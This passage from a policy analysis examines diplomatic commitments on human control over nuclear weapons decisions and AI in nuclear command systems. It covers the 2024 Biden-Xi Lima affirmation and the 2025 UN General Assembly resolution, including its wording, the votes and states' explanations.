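China did not endorse the blueprint, although in 2023 it had supported the "call to action" from The Hague, which Lee describes as modest. The sentence on nuclear weapons is a plausible reason. A longer version of the Reuters report, on Swissinfo, lists human control in nuclear weapons employment among the details that the blueprint added. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), the White House had already disclosed that China refused to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans. But the blueprint also added detail on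 risk assessments, conditions for human control and confidence-building measures. China may have disliked any of these, or the forum itself, since it prefers to hold such discussions at the UN.

### What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima

Two months later, China did accept a statement about nuclear weapons. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, for the last time before Donald Trump took office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both affirmed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

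Biden and Xi had agreed at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023 to work on AI safety and risk. Their officials then held talks on AI, and each country co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, took questions about the resulting agreement in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). A reporter reminded him that China had refused to sign in Seoul and asked how Beijing's position had changed. Sullivan declined to speak for China. Pressed again, he did not explain the change but said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

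One way to fill them is to notice how much less the Lima sentence asks:

| | Three-state formula, as repeated in Seoul | Lima affirmation |
|---|---|---|
| What people keep | Control and involvement | Control |
| What it applies to | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Attack warnings and their assessment | Covered where critical | Not covered |
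| Sending and carrying out the order | Covered where critical | Not covered |
| Who judges what is critical | Each state | Nobody needs to |

China could therefore affirm the Lima sentence and still let software detect an attack, judge whether it is real and rank the responses. The sentence alone would not prevent the United States from doing the same.

The narrower wording can't fully explain why China agreed in Lima, though. If GZERO Media's account is right, China had earlier refused to commit even to human decisions on nuclear use, which is all the Lima statement covers. One guess is that China preferred a statement between two presidents, which treated it as an equal, to a text from someone else's summit. Another is that Beijing wanted something settled before Trump returned.

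The word "decision" also leaves a loophole. Suppose a leader in peacetime switches on a system that will launch if it loses contact with the capital and detects explosions, and years later it launches with nobody involved. The government could argue that a human controlled the decision by making it in advance. A strict reading of "involvement" would rule out this argument under the three-state formula, but the Lima sentence does not use that word.

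It does have an advantage over the three-state formula, because it is easy to describe a plain breach, in which a machine makes the choice to launch. Outsiders might never find out that such a machine existed, but they would know what to look for. The sentence does not mention AI either, although the paragraph around it is about AI. Read literally, it applies equally to a machine that makes the choice by simple fixed rules.

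Asked about the danger, Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He was concerned that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in these fields. He defended the affirmation by saying "You need to start somewhere", which is a fair diplomatic argument. It also implies that the two governments had promised not to do something neither was about to do. The affirmation required little of either government, and its value depends mostly on whether they built on it.

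#### Do the two accounts agree?

After the meeting in Lima, each government published its own summary. The Chinese summary "echoed this point" about human control, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, although the foreign ministry did not immediately answer a request for further comment. The two accounts therefore agree in substance, but their wording may differ, and in a sentence this short a different verb or noun could matter.

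The American version reflects both sides. The White House added that the leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". This looks like China's language, because China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative had called for a "prudent and responsible attitude". Sullivan presented the nuclear affirmation as the two countries' first, and the public-radio station WUTC (2024) reported that China had not made this statement before.

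Neither government had promised to keep repeating the sentence. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, he replied, "No, obviously not," and said the new administration would make its own decisions. Within five months, both countries had an obvious occasion to restate the sentence at the UN.

### The Secretary-General asks for views

On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In the resolution, states affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. They also asked the Secretary-General to collect their views on its opportunities and dangers for peace and security, with a focus on matters other than autonomous weapons.

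The United Nations disarmament office wrote to all member states on 12 February 2025. The UN report of 5 June, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), includes the replies that arrived by 11 April. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states replied in time: China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. The United States and North Korea did not.

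China and France both left nuclear weapons out, while several states that have none brought them up:

| State | Has nuclear weapons? | Nuclear weapons in its reply |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Not mentioned |
| France | Yes | Not mentioned |
| United States | Yes | No reply by 11 April 2025 |
| North Korea | Yes | No reply by 11 April 2025 |
| Chile | No | Repeats the Seoul formula almost word for word, with its disarmament proviso |
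| Egypt | No | Warns of "unknown risks" from more autonomous nuclear weapons |
| Germany | No | Warns of "serious repercussions" for stability and escalation if AI enters nuclear command systems |
| Greece | No | Calls AI in nuclear command and decision support one of the "most alarming" challenges |

China's reply is the more surprising of the two because it did not cite the commitment its president had affirmed in Lima less than five months earlier, which was on the very subject of the inquiry. China listed its 2021 position paper and its 2023 initiative as evidence of its responsible approach. It again called for prudence, opposed the pursuit of "absolute military superiority", and wanted "relevant weapons systems" to stay under human control. The United States had sent nothing by the deadline, so neither party to the Lima affirmation used the collection to repeat it.

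France did not cite the three-state pledge either, though it had helped to write it. Most of its reply is about ordinary military uses, one of which shows how hard it is to define human control. The French forces use a system called Oreille d'or ("golden ear") to analyse huge amounts of acoustic data, so that operators can concentrate on "value-added signals only". The operators decide what to do with those signals, but only after the software has selected them. An early-warning system that passed on only the alerts it classified as important would put a duty officer in the same position. France acknowledged this difficulty in general terms, calling it a "complex issue" to work out what human control is appropriate without restricting what a system can do.

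The inquiry was broad, and a state could answer it honestly without mentioning nuclear weapons. Nobody had asked China or France what they allow in their command systems, so their silence on the subject was not a refusal to answer. But Chile, Egypt, Germany and Greece received the same letter and evidently thought nuclear weapons belonged in their answers. Egypt also expressed doubt about pledges in general, observing that governments claim their doctrine keeps humans in control but that some may still be tempted to make their weapons more autonomous to further their military interests.

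Guterres's staff also summarised the replies without naming who said what. Several states stressed human control over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, and worried about AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The summary also mentions the commitment of "certain nuclear-weapon States" to the three-state formula, and a proposal to discuss AI and nuclear weapons in the Conference on Disarmament, where any of the nine nuclear-armed states can block the agenda.

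States disagreed about human control even outside the nuclear context. Many wanted it preserved at all times, while others considered phrases such as "meaningful human control" too poorly defined. The summary also records a view that this phrase could hold back legitimate research or unduly restrict military AI. States had argued about this in Geneva for years over conventional weapons, and the same dispute would arise in any attempt to turn the nuclear pledges into a common standard.

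In his own conclusions, Guterres asked for less than he had in 2023 but was clearer about which states he was addressing. He urged "all States that possess these weapons" to agree that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "any decision on nuclear use be made by humans, not machines". The request is addressed to all nine nuclear-armed states, including India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. His 2023 request covered control over nuclear weapons in general, while this one, like the Lima affirmation, covers only the decision to use them and not the information behind it. He may have judged that the other nuclear-armed states would agree to no more than the United States and China had already accepted.

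He also pointed out that governments had discussed military AI mostly outside the UN. This was true of the nuclear discussions, whose main texts came from meetings in The Hague, Seoul and Lima. He recommended that the General Assembly take concrete steps that autumn towards a dedicated process on military AI, open to all states.

The Security Council returned to AI in December 2024 and again in an open debate on 24 September 2025. UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality* (2025) quotes Guterres telling the September meeting that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". He also said that humans must always keep authority over "life-and-death decisions", a phrase that covers drone strikes as well as nuclear launches.

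In response to his recommendation of a dedicated process, the General Assembly agreed only to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

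## The General Assembly resolution of 2025: its text and the votes

In July 2025, a month after Guterres published his report on military AI, Mexico began consulting other delegations on a resolution solely about AI in nuclear command systems. It submitted a draft on 16 October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the UN library's entry for the General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control* (2025). All six belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a 2017 ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined. Kazakhstan and Kiribati have both had nuclear tests on their territory. Ten more states, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, added their names later.

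More delegations than ever were worried about AI in NC3, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Mozambique warned that most current safeguards "predate the age of algorithmic warfare".

Mexico presented the draft to the First Committee on 30 October. Its delegate told the others "This is your text" because the draft reflected the proposals Mexico had received since July, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate also promised that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process.

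### What Mexico gave up

The operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Assembly acts, did not change after 16 October. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints them under that date, and they match the adopted text. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025) lists no revised version. Mexico must therefore have made its concessions in informal consultations, before the draft had a UN document number. The best evidence of what it gave up is other delegations' statements after the vote, recorded in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

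Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost "a considerable portion" of its ambition on nuclear disarmament and risk reduction. It also regretted that the nuclear-weapon States had rebuffed Mexico despite these efforts to find agreement. Egypt seems to have disliked even the phrase "possible risks" in the title. Its delegate said the risks of bringing AI into the whole life cycle of nuclear weapons "are real and not possible".

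Switzerland, which also voted in favour, commended Mexico for "better focusing and balancing the text". Japan abstained but also praised the revisions. These comments suggest that Mexico cut mostly passages on disarmament and narrowed the text to command systems.

The wording probably reflects some of the bargaining. States are to report "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security", and forums are to act within their existing mandates. The preamble has a paragraph on the benefits of AI, but it covers only benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, and does not mention better warning or safer command. Switzerland thought the text could have shown more clearly how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

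In the preamble, the UN General Assembly also "takes note" of two earlier pledges, neither praising nor criticising them. The first is the Lima affirmation by the United States and China, after which the Assembly calls for "other similar explicit declarations". The second is the formula on informing and executing sovereign decisions, which the Assembly quotes without the closing words on nuclear weapons employment. All four governments it names later declined to vote for the resolution.

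### The four operative paragraphs

In paragraph 1, the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until those weapons are eliminated. The demand covers warning, planning and communications as well as the launch decision, which is the widest reading of human control.

The demand applies to these systems "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" means the paragraph also covers systems without AI, such as an automatic launch system that runs on fixed rules.

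The paragraph is broad but not necessarily strict. "Oversight" requires less than the "involvement" in the French and British wording, and a government could claim to provide oversight by supervising its warning network as a whole. The Assembly defined neither "control" nor "oversight", and Mennesson and Harjani list both definitions among the unsettled questions.

Switzerland made a related complaint that the text ignores what is specific about human control in the nuclear field. I think this is the best criticism of the resolution. Diplomats developed much of their vocabulary for human control in talks on conventional autonomous weapons, where a central question is whether a person selects the target. In a nuclear crisis, the harder question is what the person deciding has time to check, and the resolution gives no guidance on this.

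In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges "nuclear-weapon States that have not yet done so" to adopt and publish policies and doctrines that contain two promises: that NC3 systems with AI will stay under human control and oversight, and that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

The verb "initiate" in the second promise can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, a machine initiates a decision only if it starts a nuclear attack by itself. On a wider reading, a warning system that triggers an emergency call to the president has initiated a decision, even though the president then makes it. The drafters presumably meant the narrow reading, since the wider one could rule out automatic alerts that every government with a warning system would want to keep.

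The most demanding word in paragraph 2 is "operationalizing", which means that governments are supposed to put their promises into practice as well as state them. In the earlier pledges, governments mostly stated promises without explaining how they would carry them out. Britain, for instance, did not explain in its 2022 promise who checks a machine's output or what happens when an officer disagrees with it.

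The Assembly then urges states to inform "relevant forums" about the measures and how they work. This is the closest the resolution comes to letting outsiders check anything, but it is weak because reporting is voluntary and any state can withhold details on grounds of national security. A state that published one new sentence of doctrine and disclosed nothing else could claim to have done most of what the resolution asks.

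Paragraph 3 stresses an "urgent need" for common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control. It gives no examples, but a common understanding might be an agreed list of the steps at which a person must check a machine's output, and a confidence-building measure might be advance notice of a major change to a warning system. The paragraph assigns the work to the disarmament bodies, meetings of treaty parties and regional forums, without naming any of them or setting a deadline. Switzerland objected that the follow-up was not concrete enough, but Mexico had promised to create no new process, which made more concrete follow-up difficult.

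In paragraph 4, the Assembly decides to put the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026. This paragraph takes effect by itself because the Assembly controls its own agenda, while the other three depend on what governments choose to do.

### "Demands" in a text that nobody has to obey

"Demands" is about the strongest verb the Assembly can use, but a resolution that uses it is still a recommendation. In March 2022, the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw its forces from Ukraine immediately, and Russia did not. The same verb can express a binding decision in a Security Council resolution, but in an Assembly resolution it only shows governments how strongly the majority feels and gives critics wording they can quote.

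The paragraph also does not specify who should ensure that human control "is maintained". This could be a weakness, since no government has to treat the demand as addressed to it. "Maintained" implies that the control already exists, so any nuclear-armed state can reply that it has always complied.

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that Assembly resolutions can have "normative value" and can help to show that states regard a rule as legally binding. But the Court found that a series of earlier resolutions against nuclear weapons did not show this, because too many states had voted against them or abstained. Resolution 80/23 has the same problem, and none of the nine states that have NC3 systems voted for it. It would need much broader support, and those states would need to follow it to some degree, before a lawyer could use it as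 strong evidence that its demand had become law.

### Which nuclear-armed states paragraph 2 reaches

If "nuclear-weapon States" has its strict treaty meaning, the request to publish in paragraph 2 does not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The strict reading has good support. On the morning of 1 December, the Assembly adopted both resolution 80/23 and a Japanese resolution on a roadmap towards a world without nuclear weapons. The Japanese resolution's paragraph on North Korea, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, confirms that the country "cannot and will never be recognized as a nuclear-weapon State". It would be strange if the same term in resolution 80/23 included North Korea. Mexico could also have used a broader phrase, as Guterres did in June when he addressed "all States that possess these weapons".

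However, the paragraph's purpose applies equally to all nine nuclear-armed states, since a false alarm in South Asia would be no less dangerous than one in North America. Commentators have tended to read it that way; Klare, for example, describes the resolution as a call on "the nuclear-armed states". That reading makes sense as policy, but a diplomat from one of the four could fairly answer that the text does not address them.

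The demand in paragraph 1 names no addressee and concerns nuclear command systems in general, so it covers any state that has one. Paragraph 3 is also open to all nine nuclear-armed states, at least in the Conference on Disarmament, where they are all members. The only part that does not cover the four is the request to publish and report, which would give others the most information.

### The two votes

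The First Committee voted on Friday, 31 October 2025, not on 6 November as Klare reports. The official voting list, the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), records the vote at the 22nd meeting, on 31 October. On 30 October Mexico had told delegates to expect the vote the next morning, and on 3 November the United States referred to a joint explanation that France had given "on Friday". By 6 November the committee had moved on to disarmament machinery, as the United Nations' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025) records. The committee finished its voting that day, which probably explains Klare's mistaken date.

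The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it both times, as did Argentina and Burundi. The Central African Republic also voted against it in December.

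The committee also voted separately on the sixth paragraph of the draft's preamble, in which the Assembly expresses concern that flaws in AI, including hallucinations, could lead to accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and on paragraph 4, which is about returning to the subject in 2026.

| State | Committee: flaws in AI | Committee: return to the subject in 2026 | Committee: whole text | Assembly: whole text |
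|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| France | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
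| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

The official list confirms how China, India and Pakistan voted in committee, and Mennesson and Harjani report that all three abstained in the Assembly too. Pakistan was the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states to vote for any part of the text in committee, and it did so only for the part about the flaws of AI.

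The paragraph on flaws passed by 94 votes to 8 with 47 abstentions, with fewer votes in favour than the resolution as a whole. Switzerland abstained, objecting that "malfunction, exploitation and intrusion" are dangers of digital systems generally, not of AI in particular, and that the wording might exaggerate by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The first objection is fair, because a hacker can break into a warning network that has no AI. The second is weaker, since the wording is only that flawed outputs "could have" such results, and people may well act on a flawed output.

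Paragraph 4, which put the subject on the next agenda, passed by 101 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Five nuclear-armed states voted against it. Workload may partly explain their opposition, at least for the United States, which asked sponsors of annual nuclear resolutions to submit them only every two or three years.

Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows that the Assembly passed the paragraph on flaws by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions, and paragraph 4 by 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions. It lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia as the states that asked for votes on the text or its parts.

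There was no separate vote on paragraph 1, so there is no record of which states object to the demand for human control itself. A government could vote against the whole text and still say it agreed with the principle. The nuclear-armed states gave other reasons for their votes, mostly about balance and the choice of forum.

On 1 December the Assembly also adopted its general resolution on military AI, which set up the informal exchanges, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against that text too. France, Britain, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained, so their difficulty was evidently with the nuclear text and not with discussing military AI at the UN.

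### Allies under American nuclear protection

The United States has promised to defend its NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and Australia, if necessary with nuclear weapons. These allies depend on American command systems working properly and have no control over them. In the committee they voted as follows:

| Ally | Flaws in AI | Return to the subject in 2026 | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | In favour | In favour | In favour |
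| Japan, Canada and Belgium | Abstained | In favour | Abstained |
| South Korea | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| The other 27 NATO members without nuclear weapons | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

Australia was the only one of these allies to vote for the resolution, and it also supported both contested paragraphs. It relies on American nuclear weapons, but it supported the demand even though the United States voted against it.

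Japan said it abstained because of "the need to strike a balance" between the risks and opportunities of AI. It acknowledged the subject's importance and offered to continue the discussion with Mexico. South Korea's vote is harder to understand. South Korea had co-hosted the Seoul summit, where about 60 states endorsed human control over critical nuclear actions, yet it opposed the paragraph on AI's flaws and then abstained on the resolution as a whole. Its statement on 3 November dealt with a different resolution. The vote could have been a considered objection to the wording or a mistake.

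Mexico's concessions won over no nuclear-armed states, but they may have had some effect on those states' allies. At the same meeting, the committee voted on a resolution about carrying out nuclear disarmament commitments, which Mexico also sponsored, with Egypt, Ireland and others. All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons, along with South Korea, voted against that resolution but abstained on the AI one. The subjects are different, and these allies might have been less opposed to the AI resolution whatever Mexico wrote. But including more on disarmament, as Egypt wanted, would probably have pushed some of them back towards voting no.

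The votes also divided the European Union. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, the four members outside NATO, voted in favour, France voted against, and the other 22 abstained. The EU later urged Russia and other nuclear-armed states to commit to human control, although its own members had not agreed on the resolution's version of human control.

Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, called the resolution an important step and took the opposition and abstentions of nuclear-armed states and some of their allies as a sign of "grave danger". That seems too harsh on some of the allies, since Japan, Canada and Belgium abstained on the text but voted to bring the subject back the following year.

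## Why the nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution or abstained

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states told the First Committee why they would not vote for Mexico's draft on AI in nuclear command systems. Five of them (the United States, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) affirmed in the same statements that humans control, or decide on, the use of nuclear weapons. They objected to other aspects of the draft, mainly its balance, vocabulary and scope.

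Each delegation had five minutes for all the nuclear drafts it wanted to discuss, so it usually gave the AI draft only a few sentences. The French delegate's microphone cut out while she was still talking about a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Southeast Asia, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025). The reasons that Russia, China, India and Pakistan gave also come from automatic transcripts, so individual words may be wrong.

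| State | Vote | Reasons given to the committee | On humans and nuclear weapons, in the same statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | Too little about AI's benefits | Repeated the three-state formula |
| Russia | Against | No agreed definitions; wrong scope and wrong forum | Nothing |
| China | Abstained | Too much about risk; touches sensitive systems | Keeps its weapons safe, reliable and controllable |
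| India | Abstained | Unclear concepts; AI might help; stigma | Humans would decide on use |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Leaves out wider risks; ignores differences in secrecy | Only humans should decide on use |
| Israel | Against | None | Nothing |
| North Korea | Against | None | Nothing |

India and Pakistan had joined neither the three-state formula nor the Lima affirmation. Their statements on human decisions match the narrowest reading of human control, which covers only the launch decision. Counting China's affirmation in Lima, six of the nine nuclear-armed states had now publicly accepted at least that much. An explanation of vote is a weak form of commitment, since a diplomat can deliver it in one sentence and the government need never mention it again. But the drafters had asked in the preamble for more declarations like the one in Lima, and India and Pakistan made them despite declining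 to support the text.

Israel explained its votes on five other nuclear drafts over two days of meetings, and North Korea explained its opposition to paragraphs about its own weapons in three others. Neither mentioned the AI draft, so the committee's debate does not show why they opposed it.

### Too little about the benefits

France spoke for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the written version, *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three governments objected only that the draft resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of the use of artificial intelligence applications". They then repeated, almost word for word, their 2022 pledge of human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.

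The pledge, which Joe Biden's administration had helped to write, had therefore survived the change of government in Washington. Donald Trump's administration endorsed it at the UN in the joint statement. The American delegate referred the committee back to that statement three days later, so the endorsement was not a French drafting error.

The objection justifies a vote against the draft only if three claims are true: that AI could make nuclear command safer or more reliable, that a UN text on the risks ought to acknowledge this, and that the omission is serious enough to reject everything else in the text. Several other governments accepted the first two. Australia told the committee that AI is "neither inherently positive or negative" and that the text needed more on the opportunities, including any help AI could give in reducing nuclear risk, according to the United Nations transcript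 of 30 October. Switzerland made a similar complaint, and both countries voted in favour. Japan and India also wanted more balance, or at least less stigma attached to AI, and abstained.

Of the governments that made this complaint, two voted in favour, two abstained and three voted against, so it can't explain why their votes differed. It also fits only one of the votes that the three Western governments cast on individual paragraphs. A government worried about balance might well oppose the preambular paragraph on AI's flaws. But the three also voted against putting the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, even though they could have asked then for the missing paragraph on benefits.

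The resolution also allows states to pursue those benefits. The Assembly demanded human control over command systems "including those that integrate" AI, so it assumed that some would. A government could comply while using AI to sort radar data, route messages and compare sensor readings, as long as people remained in charge of the system.

The three states that accept the principle but voted no gave no further reason, so any explanation is inference. The most likely one is that the Assembly's demand covers the command system as a whole, while their own pledge covers only the actions that each government considers critical. Voting for the resolution would have meant accepting a wider promise, and their critics could have cited the vote against them for years. They were clearly alert to this kind of problem. In the same statement they denied that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons contributes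 in any way to customary international law, the unwritten law that forms when states follow a practice because they believe it binds them.

The three could have supported the principle while rejecting the text by asking for a separate vote on paragraph 1, the demand for human control, and voting yes on it. They did not ask for one. India requested separate votes on four paragraphs of another draft resolution at the same session, which set up an expert group on disarmament verification, and then supported the resolution, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 November. Delegations may have had tactical reasons for leaving paragraph 1 alone, so this is only a hint, but it suggests that the three did not regard the demand as a harmless restatement of their own pledge.

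A defender of the three governments could answer that people judge a resolution by more than its numbered paragraphs. The title refers to "possible risks", the preamble warns of accidental nuclear use, and the only benefits the text recognises are for disarmament. A government modernising its command system might fear that officials, journalists and parliaments will conclude that any AI in the system is reckless. India made this point most clearly when it said that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. The worry is reasonable, but it is a better reason to abstain than to vote against the resolution.

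### Benefits that depend on people checking

Neither the three Western governments nor India named a specific benefit, though India said that AI might have positive effects on nuclear command systems. The two most obvious possible benefits are fewer false alarms and communications that keep working despite jamming and damage.

The communications benefit is easier to accept because a person makes the decision before the software searches for a working route.

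The benefit is harder to judge for false alarms, because it depends on how people behave once the software is running. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 false alarms a year reach a duty officer, who wrongly passes on 1 in 1,000 to the national leadership. The leadership then receives one false alarm a year. Now suppose that AI removes nine-tenths of the false alarms before they reach the officer.

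| | False alarms reaching the officer each year | Share wrongly passed on | False alarms reaching the leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 a year |
| With AI, officer equally good at spotting them | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 every ten years |
| With AI, officer more trusting | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 a year |
| With AI, officer much more trusting | 100 | 1 in 20 | 5 a year |

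The last column is the product of the two before it. If AI cuts the number of false alarms tenfold but the officer becomes ten times as likely to let one through, the gain disappears, and any further increase in that likelihood leaves the country worse off than before.

Automation bias is one reason the officer might get worse. Another is that the 100 remaining alarms are the ones the software failed to filter out, so they are probably the most convincing of the original 1,000. Even a perfectly attentive officer who didn't defer to the software might pass on a larger share of them.

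In the software's favour, the officer has a tenth as many alarms and can spend much longer on each one. If procedures require a call to a radar station that doesn't use the same software, the officer might even wrongly pass on a smaller share of them. This is the best argument for AI in warning, and the three governments would have strengthened their case by making it. The real figures are secret, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table any country would be in.

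The arithmetic also leaves out the risk that a filter tuned to remove nine-tenths of false alarms will also remove a warning of a real attack. A state that fears a surprise strike will worry about this at least as much as about false alarms. The filter's designers may then let more alarms through, which would reduce the benefit.

In every row, the software's value depends on the person checking it. If the potential benefits are a reason to want AI in a warning system, they are also a reason to protect that checking. Paragraph 1 was a loosely worded attempt to do so. The objection about benefits is therefore a poor reason to reject the resolution, though it is a decent reason to add a paragraph to it.

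### No agreed definition of AI or human control

Russia gave the fullest explanation of the nine nuclear-armed states and was the only one to explain its position before the vote. Its delegate called the initiative "clearly premature", according to the United Nations transcript, and urged other delegations to vote against it too.

The argument against the resolution is that states share no definition of artificial intelligence or of human control, so any commitment would be speculative and each government would interpret it to suit itself. A further objection is that other international talks on military AI are still far from producing results, and the Assembly would prejudge them by adopting the text.

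Russia is right that the resolution lacks definitions and that this matters. The gap would cause the most difficulty in paragraph 2, where the Assembly asks for promises about command systems that use AI, because a government could call its software "automated" and claim that the request did not apply.

But the resolution's lack of a definition of AI makes little difference to its main demand, which is for human control of nuclear command systems whether or not they use AI. People disagree about whether a leader who picks from a list ranked by software is in control, but nobody would say that a missile is under human control if it launches itself with no person involved and no way to stop it. States can rule out that case while they continue to argue about the ranked list. They have previously agreed to rules without defining a key term. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't define "nuclear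 weapon", yet the Soviet Union helped write it and Russia has supported it ever since.

Russia's position also makes it hard to see how states would agree on the definitions. In paragraph 3 of the draft, the Assembly called for common understandings of human control, and in paragraph 4 it arranged to return to the subject the following year. Russia voted against paragraph 4 and against the text as a whole. It also voted against the companion resolution on military AI, under which governments would hold some of the discussions that Russia said were too immature to prejudge. The Geneva expert group, which Russia had preferred in 2023, deals with non-nuclear weapons, so a definition agreed there would not settle anything about nuclear command.

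Russia makes a similar argument about verification, the methods by which states check that others are disarming. In the same speech, it opposed the proposed expert group, arguing that technical work should wait until negotiators know what a future disarmament treaty will require. There may be good reasons for caution in both fields, but in practice Russia's position delays verification until there is a treaty and a pledge until there is a definition, and Russia proposed no way of reaching either.

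Russia's objection is still partly right, because a vague commitment can do harm if someone relies on it. Suppose a government believes that a rival has promised to have people check every attack warning, and so during a crisis moves its forces in a way that only a careful human would recognise as harmless. If the rival understood "oversight" to mean that an engineer had approved the software years earlier, the promise has made the situation more dangerous. This is a reason to specify what people must check, as Switzerland wanted, though it still voted for the resolution.

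India shared some of Russia's concern. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate described AI in nuclear command as "a very complex subject" that needs further deliberation, including on concepts that states still understand differently. India abstained, which is a more natural response to uncertainty than voting against. Oddly, though, it also abstained on paragraph 4, which provided for further deliberation.

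### A matter for the states that have the weapons

Russia also argued that states should not separate AI in nuclear command from the wider question of strategic stability, and should discuss it "primarily among states possessing nuclear weapons" because the subject is extremely sensitive. Strategic stability usually means that no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first, even in a crisis.

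The first claim is about what to discuss, and the second is about who should discuss it. Russia did not develop the first, but a case for it is easy to make. A state may face a rival whose accurate missiles are a few minutes' flight from its capital. Promising to have people check every warning would be much riskier for that state than for the rival, if the rival has an ocean on either side and submarines that can retaliate weeks later. The first state might reasonably refuse to discuss its software until the rival agrees to discuss its missiles.

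Even so, nuclear powers have often agreed on one danger at a time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, signed an agreement on nuclear accidents in 1971 and agreed in 1988 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. All three agreements were useful even though none settled the overall balance between the two countries, which counts against Russia's first claim. The General Assembly had no role in any of them, which supports Russia's second claim.

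Pakistan also thought the text too narrow but drew a different conclusion. Its delegate said that the risks extend beyond nuclear command systems, because the growing use of AI decision support and fully autonomous systems in regions with nuclear weapons can lead to escalation. Pakistan presumably had South Asia in mind. If an Indian or Pakistani commander acted on a faulty AI assessment during a border clash, the crisis could turn nuclear even with no AI in either country's launch procedures, and the resolution would do nothing to address that risk.

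The criticism is sound, but it supports a different forum from the one Russia prefers. In a written statement to the First Committee, Pakistan argued that governance of military AI must be "anchored in the UN, grounded in equity and inclusivity", and warned that developing countries could be left out of setting the rules. Russia and Pakistan both wanted a broader discussion, but Pakistan wanted it to include more states than Russia did.

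Russia opposed both this narrow resolution and its companion, which addressed military AI more broadly. Its reasons for opposing the companion may have been different, and general military AI is not the same subject as strategic stability.

Russia has a practical point about who should take part. Only nuclear-armed states know what their command systems contain, and only they can change them. Australia, which supported the resolution, also called these states "integral to any future discussions" and encouraged Mexico to keep engaging them. Technical talks about warning software would surely make more progress among the few governments that run it than among all 193 UN member states.

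States without nuclear weapons would all have to live with the consequences of a nuclear war started by mistake, and most of them have no other way of raising the subject. Zimbabwe (2025) explained in writing that it voted for the draft as "a clear and unequivocal demand" for "total and uncompromised human control". In its speech, Zimbabwe added that nuclear-weapon States are accountable to the whole international community. A state doesn't need access to secret software to demand human control.

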